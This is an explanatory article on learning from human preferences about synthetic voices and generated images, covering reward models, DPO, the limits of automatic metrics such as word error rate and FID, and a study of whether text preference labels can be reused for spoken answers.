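# Collecting human preferences about synthetic voices and generated images

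## What does it mean to learn from preferences about voices and images?

Preference learning trains AI systems on people's choices between outputs. A person sees or hears two responses to the same request and picks the better one. A model learns to predict such choices, and developers then adjust the system to produce more of what people picked. Researchers developed much of the modern method on written text. Developers now also use it for systems that generate speech or images, where it is often hard to describe what makes one output better than another.

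Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns written text into spoken audio. A voice assistant can use one program to transcribe the user's words, a language model to write a reply, and a TTS system to read the reply aloud. A speech-to-speech model does all of this in one model that takes in and produces audio, so the user's tone, which a transcript would omit, can affect the answer. Much of the difference between a good synthetic voice and a bad one is in prosody, which is the melody, rhythm, stress and pausing of speech. An image generator makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt.

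### From one comparison to a trained generator

Suppose a text-to-speech system reads the sentence "Your flight has been cancelled" twice. One clip is brisk and cheerful, and the other is slower and lower in pitch. A rater listens to both and picks the slower one. The two clips and the rater's choice form a preference pair. The rater doesn't have to explain what is wrong with the cheerful clip, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

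*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected such pairs for images through a web application. A user typed a prompt, the application showed two images, and the user chose one or declared a tie. A new image then replaced the rejected one and the user chose again. The resulting public dataset holds more than half a million examples.

Raters could instead score each output out of five, but people use the scale differently, and they tend to judge each item against the ones they have just seen or heard anyway. *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (Broukhim, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, cites several studies in which people agreed more on rankings than on absolute scores.

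The next step is a reward model, which learns from human judgments to score outputs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early application to text, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) took a language model that could already write summaries and added a final layer that outputs a single number. The speech company Fish Audio (2026) built a similar reward model for its Drama 3 generator. This reward model takes the script, some recordings of the target voice and the candidate clip, and returns one number.

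Those numbers need a link to the raters' choices. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If outputs i and j have scores r_i and r_j, the probability that a rater prefers i is

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j)))

If the reward model gives the slow clip 2.0 and the cheerful clip 1.0, the difference is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the formula gives 1/1.37, or a 73% chance that a listener prefers the slow clip. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give about 95%. The formula uses only the difference, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, and a single score means little on its own.

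Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives a high probability to the choices raters made. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. Here the rater chose the slow clip, so the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the rater had chosen the cheerful clip, the loss would have been −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and the adjustment would have been larger. Kirstain and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each image.

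The formula assumes that every output has one underlying score and that raters differ only by noise. If half the raters love the cheerful voice and the other half hate it, the best-fitting probability is 50%, the same as for two clips that nobody can tell apart.

Once developers have a reward model, they no longer need a person for every comparison. In reinforcement learning, the generator produces clips, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring clips more likely. The danger is that the generator wanders off into strange outputs that the reward model has never met and scores badly wrong. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

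R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π_new(y|x) / π_start(y|x) )

Here x is the request, y is the output, and the two π terms are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to that output. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, an output that has become twenty times as likely as at the start loses 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3 points of reward. The penalty keeps outputs close to those the reward model learned from and discourages the generator from producing only one kind of answer.

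Nearly all the modern audio systems in the review by Broukhim and colleagues use this kind of penalty. Fish Audio, a recent exception, dropped it and limited the drift in other ways. The generator makes eight takes of each script, and each take is rewarded according to its expected win rate against the others. Above a cap, a higher raw score does not increase the reward. Training runs for only a few steps, each averaged over 1,536 scripts. Small batches and many steps had pushed earlier versions toward over-optimisation, where the score rises while real quality stalls or falls.

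### Direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning is unstable and takes a lot of compute. Every update needs fresh samples from the current generator, and developers have to run several large models at once (*The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't need a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives it algebraically from the same penalised objective.

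For any reward function, the generator that best balances reward against drift has a known form. It takes the starting model's probability for each output, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Turning that equation around gives the reward in terms of the generator:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The rescaling factor Z(x) is very hard to compute because it sums over every possible output, but it depends only on the request. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same request, so Z(x) cancels. The formula then expresses the rater's choice in terms of the generator's own probabilities, so developers can train the generator directly on the preference pairs.

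In the flight example, if β is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of the slow clip and halved that of the cheerful one, the implied difference in reward is 0.5 × (ln 2 + ln 2), or about 0.69. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this to a 67% chance that a rater prefers the slow clip. Further updates raise the probability of the slow clip and lower that of the cheerful one, with the most weight on pairs that the generator still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a language model's output can degenerate without this weighting.

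Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it a little at a time, and the probability of the finished picture is hard to calculate. The version of DPO for these models therefore works on the whole path from noise to picture. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes how, in practice, each preference pair adjusts the noise removal at every step.

### What automatic measures miss

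Human comparisons cost money, and speech engineers have cheaper measures. To calculate word error rate, a speech recogniser transcribes the synthetic clip, and software counts the wrong, missing and added words, then divides by the number of words in the script. Character error rate does the same with characters. For speaker similarity, a neural network turns two recordings into lists of numbers, and the measure is the cosine of the angle between them. Developers also use both measures as training rewards. *SwanVoice* (2026) averages speaker similarity and a pronunciation score based on the error rate. The *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) states that traditional automatic metrics fail to capture naturalness and expressiveness, but its own reward includes word error rate and similarity.

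Neither measure has much to do with delivery. A flat, robotic reading can have a perfect error rate if it pronounces every word clearly. In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained a Korean call-centre voice with rewards for a low character error rate and for speech to which a recogniser assigned a high probability. Errors fell from 2.90% to 2.20%, but the voice's pitch flattened toward a monotone. Listeners, who compared clips blind for pitch and flow, liked the result least of all the systems in the test. Its Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses as in chess, fell from 1150 to 754. On the usual chess scale, a gap of that size means losing about nine comparisons in ten.

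Shin and colleagues then returned to the original voice and applied DPO, using 200 new human preference pairs in each round. After two rounds, the rating was 1190 and the error rate was 3.60%. With only 596 votes spread over nine systems, the small lead over the original voice could easily be due to chance, but the collapse under the automatic reward is far too large to be explained that way.

Fish Audio tested the similarity measure on recordings of people, so the results did not depend on a speech generator. Four speakers had read the same sentences plainly and in several other styles. Speaker similarity was higher for the plain reading than for the whisper in 99.7% of pairs, even though the same person was speaking. The company's reward model scored the whisper higher in 62.2% of pairs when the script called for a whisper and in 10.6% when it did not, which is roughly the desired behaviour.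 But when the script called for a happy reading, the happy version scored higher only 38.5% of the time.

Images have a similar gap. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones, using features that an image classifier extracts from each, and a lower distance is supposed to be better. The calculation doesn't use the prompts, so shuffling the images among them would leave the FID unchanged. Kirstain and colleagues asked people to rank images from nine versions of image generators. The correlation between the human rankings and FID's was −0.900, meaning that people tended to prefer images from the versions that FID ranked worst. Kirstain and colleagues suspect that people favour vivid pictures, which look less like the ordinary photographs in the reference set.

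The 2023 study covered only nine versions, but later evidence supports the same conclusion. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *TRIG*, sorted images into 24 groups by how realistic people had judged them to be. FID should fall as realism rises, but it rose slightly, with a correlation of +0.27. In a second study, based on 4,800 choices about texture, the correlation was +0.47.

Other scores take the prompt into account. CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, can measure how well an image fits its description, but people don't necessarily like an image that fits well. Scores trained on human preferences come closer to measuring what people like, but according to *Guidance Matters* (2026), they are biased and tend to be higher for images with bright colours.

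### Measuring opinion and agreement

Researchers collect human judgments in two main forms. A mean opinion score (MOS) is the average of listeners' ratings of single clips, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. In an A/B test, raters choose between two outputs.

It matters whether raters agree, but a raw percentage can mislead because two people who choose by tossing coins will agree half the time. When raters sort items into categories, kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two raters agree on 80% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two raters. In *ACVA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well image generators depict abstract concepts, three annotators who scored 90 images reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.515.

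Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with rankings, continuous ratings and missing answers. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variation in ratings that comes from the items rated rather than the raters or noise. Researchers report it for a single rater or for the average of a panel. The ICC is normally higher for a panel's average because the raters' individual quirks partly cancel out.

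### A young practice in audio

Broukhim and colleagues searched the literature in March 2025, screened 521 works and found 30 that applied preference learning to audio. Half of the 30 dealt with emotion, and most of those trained models to rank recordings, for instance by which of two clips sounded angrier. Nine papers, all from 2021 or later, trained generators. The review also lists the training signals of eleven modern systems, only four of which used human preferences or ratings. The others relied on automatic metrics or on artificial preference pairs, for example by assuming that real speech is better than synthetic speech.

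The count is rough. One reviewer did all the screening, the search terms left out "speech" because it brought in too many irrelevant papers, and a citation threshold made new preprints less likely to be included. The work by Shin and colleagues and by Fish Audio came out after the search.

Learning from preferences about voices and images uses the same mathematics as learning from preferences about text, but the rater's experience is different. A listener has to hear audio in sequence, whereas a reader can skim, jump back or compare two answers side by side. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had one group rate written answers and another rate the same answers read aloud. The listeners had to play each clip to the end at least once, and they took an average of 136 seconds per comparison, against 79 for the readers. Listeners also have to hear one clip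 before the other, and the order can affect their judgment.

Viewers can compare two images quickly because they take in each one at once and both fit on one screen. This speed may favour whatever pleases the eye. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that the scoring model they trained on such choices often scored the more attractive image higher, sometimes even when it was less faithful to the prompt.

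A voice also carries social signals apart from its words. Accent and manner of speaking hint at where a person comes from and their social background, and a tone that sounds professional in one culture can sound cold in another. Most of the studies in the 2025 review used English or Mandarin. A reward model trained on one population's choices may learn that population's attitudes toward accents as well as its judgments of quality, and preference labels alone give no way to separate the two.

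## Can preferences collected on written answers be reused for speech?

Text preference data is plentiful, but few datasets record what people chose after listening. Developers therefore often take pairs of written answers that readers have already judged, convert them to audio with a text-to-speech (TTS) system, and keep the readers' labels. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim et al., 2026), which tests this practice, describes TTS conversion as the standard way to produce preference data for speech.

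In *AudioJudge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) built a spoken test set, ChatbotArena-Spoken, from written chatbot conversations and the votes of people who had read them. *Voxtral* (2025), a report on two audio models from the company Mistral, describes a related shortcut. During preference training, the developers replaced the audio in each conversation with a transcript and had a text-based reward model rank two candidate answers. This is reasonable for Voxtral, which takes speech as input but produces written answers. It is doubtful when a voice reads the answer aloud, because the labels apply to speech only if people prefer to hear the same answer they prefer to read.

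### What makes an answer good to hear

Radio journalists have long written differently for listeners than for readers. Their handbooks recommend keeping to one idea per sentence, putting the subject near the beginning, and using few names or numbers. They also warn against hyphenated adjectives and tongue twisters.

Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024), in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, checked whether this advice applies to voice assistants. GPT-4 answered 80 requests, and each annotator rated some answers as text and others as speech on scales from 0 to 2. Relevance, helpfulness and correctness scored between 1.95 and 2.00 in both formats. The score for length fell from 1.70 in text to 1.44 in speech, and the score for amount of information from 1.72 to 1.59. Nearly all the low marks were for answers that were too long or said too much. Listeners also found the answers slightly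 harder to understand.

The team then collected SpeechPref, a set of about 20,000 preference pairs from annotators who heard both answers without seeing the text. They used it to train two small language models, Falcon and OLMo. When the prompt also included a few example answers, listeners preferred the trained models' answers to the original models' answers, or called it a tie, in about three quarters of comparisons.

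Brevity explains only part of the gain. OLMo's answers shrank from 211 words to 96 on average, but Falcon's best version grew from 45 words to 51 and was much easier to follow. Falcon could also be too brief. When asked which nation had once colonised Goa, it answered only "Portugal", and the listener preferred a longer reply from GPT-4 that added background.

Later work has taken up the idea. *Ready to Speak* (2026) trains language models to write text that any TTS system can read without a clean-up step, and reports success with as few as ten training examples. *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) translates SpeechPref into Japanese, so it reuses choices that people made after hearing English as labels for Japanese answers.

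Some commercial assistants already give shorter answers by voice than in text. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) compared deployed systems and found that the median voice answer was 2.9 times shorter than the text answer for Claude and 9.2 times shorter for Gemini and Grok. GPT's voice and text answers were about equally long. A dataset of full-length written answers may therefore differ a good deal from the answers many voice products now give.

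### The same answers, read and heard

Cho and colleagues showed that people mark an answer down for different faults when they hear it than when they read it. But a preference label records only which answer won, so it could stay the same if both answers lose the same number of points when spoken. Broukhim and colleagues tested directly whether the winner changes.

Their material came from PRISM, a dataset by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) that holds 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores. Up to four models answered the opening prompt. The model with the highest rating then continued the conversation and offered two answers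 at each turn. *PRISM-X* (2026), which studies personalised training, also uses the dataset.

Broukhim and colleagues used only PRISM conversations in which participants could talk about anything, leaving out those steered toward values or controversy. They drew 100 prompts with two answers each, taking a quarter of these pairs from the tenth of the data where the answers differed most in length. They used Kokoro, an open-source TTS model, to generate every answer in the same neutral female voice, and checked the clips by hand for glitches and mispronunciations.

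The researchers recruited 106 people in the United States and assigned half to read answers and half to listen to them. Twelve failed an attention check, which left 48 readers and 46 listeners. Each person judged up to 20 pairs of answers. Both groups saw any earlier conversation as text on screen, then received the two answers one after the other. They scored each answer on a slider with its numbers hidden, then chose a winner or declared a tie. Every answer received about nine ratings from each group.

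The researchers compared the answers' average ratings for each prompt. Readers and listeners gave the higher average rating to the same answer on 53 of the 100 prompts, about as often as expected by chance.

### Does the 53% figure show that listening changes the winner?

It is hard to tell how strongly the 53% figure counts against reusing text labels without knowing how often two panels of readers would agree with each other. Panels of nine people are noisy, so two panels of readers would also disagree sometimes.

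An appendix to the study gives such a baseline for a subset of 30 prompts. The researchers repeatedly split the readers at random into two halves and compared which answer each half preferred. The halves agreed on 54.3% of prompts on average, and on between 43% and 67% in most splits. Listeners split the same way agreed on 56.4%. By the study's own criterion, agreement between readers and listeners is evidence of a real difference only if it falls below the 43% to 67% range, and their 53% agreement is within it.

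This baseline is probably too low for the main comparison, because each half had only four or five ratings per answer. A rough correction is possible. If differences in average rating follow a bell curve, two panels that agree on a share p of winners have a correlation of

ρ = sin(π(p − 0.5))

For p = 0.543, the correlation is about 0.13. Doubling the size of both panels raises a correlation of ρ to 2ρ/(1 + ρ), which is about 0.24 here. That corresponds to agreement on 58% of winners. The 53% figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so it is compatible with 58%.

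The readers were also less consistent on those 30 prompts than on the full set. Over all 100 prompts, the average of about nine readers' ratings had an ICC of .738. If two full panels' rating differences correlated that strongly, the panels would agree on about 76% of winners, far more than 53%. That estimate is almost certainly too high, because the ICC also rises when raters agree that one prompt received better answers than another, which doesn't help them choose between two answers to the same prompt. In a separate analysis of the full set, a single reader's ratings favored the panel's winner only 61% of the time, even though the panel's average included that reader's scores.

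So the fair benchmark is somewhere between the high fifties and the mid-seventies, and the 53% figure alone can't show how many winners changed because people listened. Having a second panel of about 45 readers rate all 100 prompts would answer this directly.

Another test in the study gives better evidence of a real effect. A model of the difference between each rater's two scores fitted the data much better when the effect of listening could vary by prompt (p < .001). Listening shifted scores toward one answer on some prompts and toward the other answer on others, and the shifts had a standard deviation of about 13 points on the 100-point scale. Listening therefore seems to change preferences on particular prompts, but it remains uncertain how often it changes which answer wins.

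### Where readers and listeners parted

The prompts on which readers and listeners disagreed most suggest some reasons for the difference. When one user asked for an interesting fact about fish, one answer gave three facts in some detail and the other gave one. Readers scored the longer answer 82 and the shorter one 48, while listeners scored them 58 and 91. A reader complained that the short answer "only gave one" fact, and a listener complained that the long one "went off course".

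Another user wanted something light to watch. One of the two answers made a sensible recommendation but then continued with invented dialogue. Readers, who could skip the dialogue, scored the two answers almost equally. Listeners had to sit through it, and they gave that answer 34 points, compared with 75 for the other.

The opposite happened with a request for a six-month wrestling storyline. One answer told a richer story but broke off halfway and crowned its champion after three months. Readers marked it down, but listeners preferred it by almost 18 points, perhaps because a timeline is hard to check while listening to more than a minute of narration.

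These are the most extreme cases out of 100, so chance probably exaggerates them. The raters' written reasons differed in the same way, but less sharply. Listeners used the words "user" and "help" more often, and readers wrote more about "detail".

Context may matter too. Readers and listeners chose different winners on 68% of the 40 prompts that made sense only with the preceding turn, against 35% of the self-contained prompts. PRISM's design could account for part of this difference. After the opening turn, both answers come from the same model and tend to be similar, so it is harder to pick the better one. But guessing would produce disagreement on only 50% of prompts, somewhat less than the 68% observed.

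The researchers also sorted the prompts by type, such as factual questions and requests for advice, but the type did not reliably predict how much preferences would shift, so developers can't yet use it to decide which text labels are safe to reuse for speech.

### Smaller gaps, length and order

Even when readers and listeners choose the same winner, their ratings can lead to different labels. When listeners declared a preference, they scored the two answers 27.9 points apart on average (median 20), compared with 41.7 points for readers (median 34).

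Developers who convert ratings into preference pairs and treat any gap under 25 points as a tie would lose more than half of the listeners' declared preferences but keep most of the readers'. In absolute terms, the readers' ratings closely matched those of the original PRISM participants, but the listeners' ratings were about seven points higher.

Length bias is the tendency to rate longer answers higher regardless of their content. Longer answers received higher ratings in both groups, but for the same increase in length, ratings rose by 4.9 points among readers and 3.5 among listeners. This difference was barely statistically significant (p = .045). PRISM is an unusual dataset for studying length bias, because Kirk and colleagues had instructed the models to keep answers to 50 words so that length would not sway the raters. Some models evidently exceeded the limit, since the answers in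 a quarter of the new study's pairs differ in length by at least 449 characters, or roughly 80 words.

Cho and colleagues found that listeners penalise long answers. This may not contradict a positive effect of length, because their annotators marked length as a separate quality and the GPT-4 answers they heard had no 50-word limit. Adding a sentence may help when a spoken answer is short but hurt when it is already long.

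Both groups also showed recency bias: the second answer gained about 2.6 points from its position, with no clear difference between reading and listening. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023) lists recency among the known biases of listening tests. Text projects can reduce recency bias by showing both answers at once, which audio doesn't allow. Listeners could replay the first clip after hearing the second, and did so in 23% of trials.

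Listeners agreed with each other at least as much as readers did. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater was .312 for audio and .241 for text, a difference that could be due to chance. Averaging about nine raters raised both to a much more usable level. The difficulty with reusing text labels therefore can't be explained by speech being too subjective to rate.

### Other voices and spoken history

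A flat, neutral voice might make all answers seem alike, which could explain the listeners' smaller rating gaps. To test this, the researchers had new raters hear 30 of the prompts in three other voices. In a second follow-up, they kept the original voice for the answers but also had TTS read the conversation history aloud, either in one voice throughout or with separate voices for the user and the assistant. The table gives the average rating gap when a rater declared a preference, and how many points ratings rose for a given increase in length. Each follow-up used its own 30 prompts, so their figures for text differ.

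| Follow-up | What raters read or heard | Rating gap | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voices | Text | 41.4 | 5.3 |
| Voices | Original voice | 29.3 | 4.7 |
| Voices | Male voice, same TTS model | 28.1 | 1.8 |
| Voices | Female voice, Qwen3-TTS | 26.1 | 3.0 |
| Voices | Expressive voice, Chatterbox | 36.7 | 6.7 |
| History | Text | 31.9 | 4.6 |
| History | Written history, spoken answers | 19.0 | 3.2 |
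| History | All spoken, one voice | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| History | All spoken, two voices | 29.1 | 1.3 |

The smaller gap persisted with the male voice and with Qwen3-TTS. It narrowed with Chatterbox, whose pitch varied almost twice as much as the original voice's. It nearly vanished when the user and the assistant had different voices. Expressiveness is a plausible cause of the Chatterbox result, but Chatterbox's speech was also faster and in a different person's voice, and its result did not differ significantly from the original voice's after correction for multiple comparisons.

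The one-voice result also needs some caution, because ten of its 22 raters barely moved the slider, which automatically shrinks the gap. Among the slower half of those raters, the gap was 19.6, close to the figure for written history.

The claim that speech reduces length bias has weaker support. The effect of length varied by voice, and with Chatterbox it was larger than in text. The effect almost disappeared when listeners also heard the conversation history. An annotation team can't rely on audio to reduce length bias without first testing the voice it plans to use.

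These voices are still a narrow sample of speech because all are synthetic and none has the hesitations or background noise of a real conversation. The answers were written for the screen, so the study tests whether text data can be reused but doesn't show how people would compare answers written for listening. All the raters lived in the United States, and 88% were native English speakers. The researchers also removed offensive and distressing material, which leaves open how people judge a spoken refusal or a reply to someone in crisis.

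Within those limits, the evidence is strong enough to reject reusing text labels for speech without checking them, but not to reject the labels entirely. They are least reliable when the answers are close in quality, or when one contains extra facts or stray text that a reader can skip. Developers can check a borrowed dataset by having one group listen to a sample of it and a second group reread the same sample. The second group is needed to show how much disagreement is ordinary noise.

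### Recommendations for annotators

Broukhim and colleagues make four recommendations to people who collect preferences about speech.

1. Set the cutoff between a preference and a tie separately for text and audio, and again for each kind of voice. The change from 19.0 to 29.1 points in the history follow-up shows how far a cutoff could be off even within audio.

2. Collect ratings on a continuous scale instead of asking only for a winner. An analyst can estimate the advantage of the second position and subtract it from a rating, but can't tell which individual A/B choices it tipped.

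3. Balance the order, so that each answer comes first for half the raters. This cancels recency bias in the average, although individual raters will then appear to disagree more than they really do.

4. Use AI ratings to decide where human raters are most needed. When GPT-4o's scores for two answers were far apart, a single person's ratings matched the human panel's winner on 76–78% of prompts. When its scores were almost equal, the match was no better than chance. The researchers suggest two raters when the AI's gap exceeds 9 points in audio or 23 in text, and three otherwise, which saves a third of the cost on the clearer prompts. The saving comes with two risks. A second human panel might not choose the same winner, and automatic judges have biases of their own, including a preference for richer content that *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) documents in speech judges.

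## What are listeners judging when they compare two voices?

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly kept the voice the same and varied the answers. TTS developers usually need the opposite comparison, in which two voices read the same words. A rater might prefer one clip because its rhythm is lifelike, because the other has a hiss in the background, or because its mood suits the message. The preference pair records which clip the rater chose, but not why. If researchers ask only for better "quality" or "naturalness", raters also have to decide for themselves which of these things count.

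### The parts of naturalness

Naturalness is how closely synthetic speech resembles a person saying the same thing. *GSRM* (Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues, 2026) divides it into six narrower qualities and adds an overall score for human-likeness. The team, mostly at Meta, needed the scores to train a speech reward model that writes an analysis of each clip before scoring it.

| Score | What annotators judged | Correlation with human-likeness |
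|---|---|---|
| Expressive intensity | How vivid or subdued the emotion sounds | Moderate |
| Expressive correctness | Whether the expression suits the words and the conversation | Moderate |
| Intonation | Pitch movement, stress and melody | Strong |
| Non-speech sounds | Whether breaths, hesitations and fillers such as "um" sound natural | Weak |
| Mispronunciation | Whether the voice gets any word wrong | Weak |
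| Pacing | Speaking rate, timing and pauses | Strong |
| Human-likeness | Overall resemblance to a person in conversation | (the comparison score) |

An average of 6.8 annotators scored each of 6,579 synthetic dialogues, which were about 49 seconds long. Their scores for intonation and pacing correlated most strongly with human-likeness. This fits the Korean call-centre experiment by Shin and colleagues, in which listeners disliked the voice with flattened pitch.

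The weak result for mispronunciation is harder to interpret. Annotators rated the other qualities on a five-point scale, but for mispronunciation they entered 1 if they heard one, 2 if they heard none and 3 if they weren't sure. Those codes have no sensible order, so a correlation computed from them means little. Even with better coding, the correlation could be weak if mispronunciations were rare, because a quality that hardly varies can't explain why some clips sound more human than others. A badly garbled name might still ruin an individual clip.

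The codes could also affect training, because the team later averaged all the scores into a single reward for a voice model. If the team averaged the codes unchanged, doubtful pronunciation would have received a higher reward than correct pronunciation. The paper describes every score at that stage as being on a five-point scale, so the team may have changed the codes by then.

It isn't obvious whether a good synthetic voice should use fillers. In one sample analysis, the reward model gave a clip without fillers 5 out of 5 for non-speech sounds and described the delivery as clean. Meta's separate rubric for the wording of spoken replies includes a spontaneity score, which a reply passes if it has features such as fillers, self-corrections or a quick "you know?", and fails if it sounds rehearsed. A fluent reply could therefore get full marks on the first rubric and zero for spontaneity on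 the second.

### What happened without pitch

Shen and colleagues also tested which acoustic information their reward model needed. Their software lines up each recording with its transcript and picks out the vowels, which carry most of the melody and rhythm of speech. It measures the pitch, loudness and length of each vowel and converts these measurements into words such as "low" or "very high". GPT-4o then writes an explanation that links these descriptions to the human ratings, and the reward model learns to produce similar explanations and scores from the audio.

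The team removed one kind of measurement at a time from the explanations and retrained the model. On 490 dialogues from a different speech system, the full model's scores had a correlation of 0.465 with human ratings. Removing pitch lowered the correlation by more than 0.12, removing vowel length lowered it moderately, and removing loudness lowered it less. The team also tested barring the explanations from discussing one quality at a time. Predictions worsened most when the explanations left out intonation or pacing and least when they left out non-speech sounds.

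These tests show what helped one model predict ratings, which may differ from what people listen for. For example, the model still had access to pitch in the audio even when its training explanations didn't mention pitch. But the results agree with the human scores, where intonation also mattered most, so together they are reasonable evidence that melody and timing drive judgments of human-likeness.

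A voice can score well on individual qualities and still score poorly overall. In one clip, a voice tells the story of a puppy's adoption. The reward model gave it 4 out of 5 for both intonation and expressive correctness and 3 for pacing, but people had given it only 2 for human-likeness. The model's analysis mentions an extremely high pitch on the word "think". One such moment may be enough for listeners to recognize a voice as synthetic.

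### Do the parts explain the choice?

In *SpeechCritic*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) checked how well judgments of separate qualities account for an overall preference. They recruited 20 native Japanese speakers who also understood English. For each comparison, three of them heard an English recording and two Japanese versions of it, then chose the better version overall, without the option of a tie. They then compared the versions on resemblance to the original speaker, emotion, timing, pronunciation and technical faults such as clipping, and could declare a tie on any of these five qualities.

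To combine the answers, the researchers scored each quality by subtracting the votes for version B from the votes for version A and dividing by the number of raters. They then added the five scores. For example, if all three raters prefer A's timing, timing scores +1. If one prefers B's emotion and the other two call it a tie, emotion scores −1/3. With ties on everything else, the total is +2/3, which predicts that A wins overall.

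This sum predicted the majority's overall choice in 93.0% of 302 comparisons. A more flexible formula that could weight the qualities differently did no better, at 92.1%. For Spanish versions, where raters agreed less, the simple sum was right 82.6% of the time.

The 93% figure may be somewhat inflated, because the raters picked the overall winner first and may then have credited it with better timing or emotion to justify their choice. Meta's form for comparing two voices instead asks about pace, intonation and tone before overall naturalness. That order has its own risk, because it reminds people which qualities they are supposed to weigh.

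Raters could tell the Japanese versions apart more often by emotion and timing than by pronunciation or technical faults. Most raters heard no clear difference in technical faults in 88% of the test comparisons, in pronunciation in 70%, in timing in 40%, and in emotion in 25%. The researchers built pairs to vary in each quality, so these percentages may not hold for other voices. Pronunciation can matter a great deal to listeners and still decide few comparisons, because the two versions often pronounce the words equally well.

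### Four questions about emotion

When raters say a voice has the right emotion, they could be answering any of four questions. Suppose one reading of "Your flight has been cancelled" sounds plainly cheerful and another sounds slightly sad. The airline has a reference recording of its usual announcer, who is always cheerful.

| Question | Cheerful reading | Sad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Which emotion is it? | Happiness | Sadness |
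| How strong is it? | Strong | Faint |
| Does it match the announcer's recording? | Closely | Poorly |
| Does it suit a passenger who will now miss a wedding? | No | Yes |

The cheerful reading wins on strength and similarity to the reference, but it is the wrong one to play to this passenger. If the passenger had wanted a cancellation to claim a refund, the last row might reverse while the first three stayed the same.

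A listener can name an emotion from the clip alone, but needs to know the situation to judge whether the emotion fits. Researchers use the term "expressive appropriateness" for how well a voice's emotion and emphasis suit the words and the situation.

Listeners who are asked one question about two voices can easily answer a different one. Huo and colleagues asked raters to judge how well the voices matched the English recording in both type and intensity of emotion, and warned them, "do not simply reward more emotion". *Louder, Longer, Livelier* found that emotional delivery can also sway automatic judges' assessments of quality.

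### Does the emotion match a reference?

The third question suits film dubbing and speech translation, where the new speech should carry the emotion of the original. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a dataset around this question in *Toward Human-Aligned Judgement of Speech Emotion Similarity*. Each item contains one recording of a person and two synthetic candidates. In about half the items, the candidates come from two TTS systems that were meant to read a new sentence with the emotion of the recording. In the rest, they come from two voice-conversion systems that kept the recorded words but changed the speaker.

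Five annotators listened to each triplet of a reference and two candidates, and answered the question "Which candidate is closer to the reference in emotion?" Their seven options were "slightly closer", "closer" and "clearly closer" for each candidate, with "SAME" in the middle. This scale measures how much closer one candidate is to the reference, not how strong its emotion is. Annotators could also choose "SAME" when neither candidate resembled the reference. If the reference sounds furious and both candidates sound bored, "SAME" is a correct answer, and rating one candidate closer may only mean that it sounds slightly less bored.

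At least three of the five annotators agreed on A, B or "SAME" for 672 of the 848 triplets in the test set (79%). On the rest, the votes split two, two and one.

The researchers then asked whether a model that recognises emotions can also judge how similar they are. They trained some models to sort speech into categories such as anger and happiness, and others to rate it on three scales: how pleasant the emotion is, how energetic it is and how much control it conveys. They trained another model directly on the annotators' comparisons. For the 635 triplets where a majority chose A or B, the table shows how often each kind of model chose the same candidate as the majority. All the models in the table start from the same pretrained speech network.

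| Training | Basis for comparing two clips | Agreement with listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Human similarity judgments | Learned features | 75.0% |
| Three emotion scales | Learned features | 71.7% |
| Three emotion scales | Predicted ratings | 66.3% |
| Emotion categories | Learned features | 70.6% |
| Emotion categories | Predicted category probabilities | 59.5% |

Guessing would agree about half the time, so the category probabilities were only a little better than chance. This makes sense, because a cold threat and a shout can both be angry. The features inside the category model kept much of the information that its final output lost, and comparing those features came within five points of the model trained on human judgments. Training on emotion labels therefore produces useful features, but comparing the labels themselves misses much of what people hear.

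Another of the team's tests shows why it is risky to assume that a synthetic voice conveys the intended emotion. The researchers added synthetic clips to the category model's training data and gave each clip the emotion label of the recording it was supposed to copy. The model's agreement with listeners fell from 70.6% to 66.6%. Some of the copies presumably didn't convey the emotion on their labels, although synthetic speech could also have confused the model in other ways.

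### Does the delivery suit the story?

In *Evaluating the Expressive Appropriateness of Speech in Rich Contexts*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead asked for a judgment of how well speech fits its context, using Mandarin audiobooks read mostly by humans. They give the example of a line of dialogue that could sound reproachful or even angry by itself, but that is best delivered with restrained amusement in the conversation around it. An emotion recogniser could correctly label a reading as angry, but it couldn't identify the anger as a mistake without the conversation.

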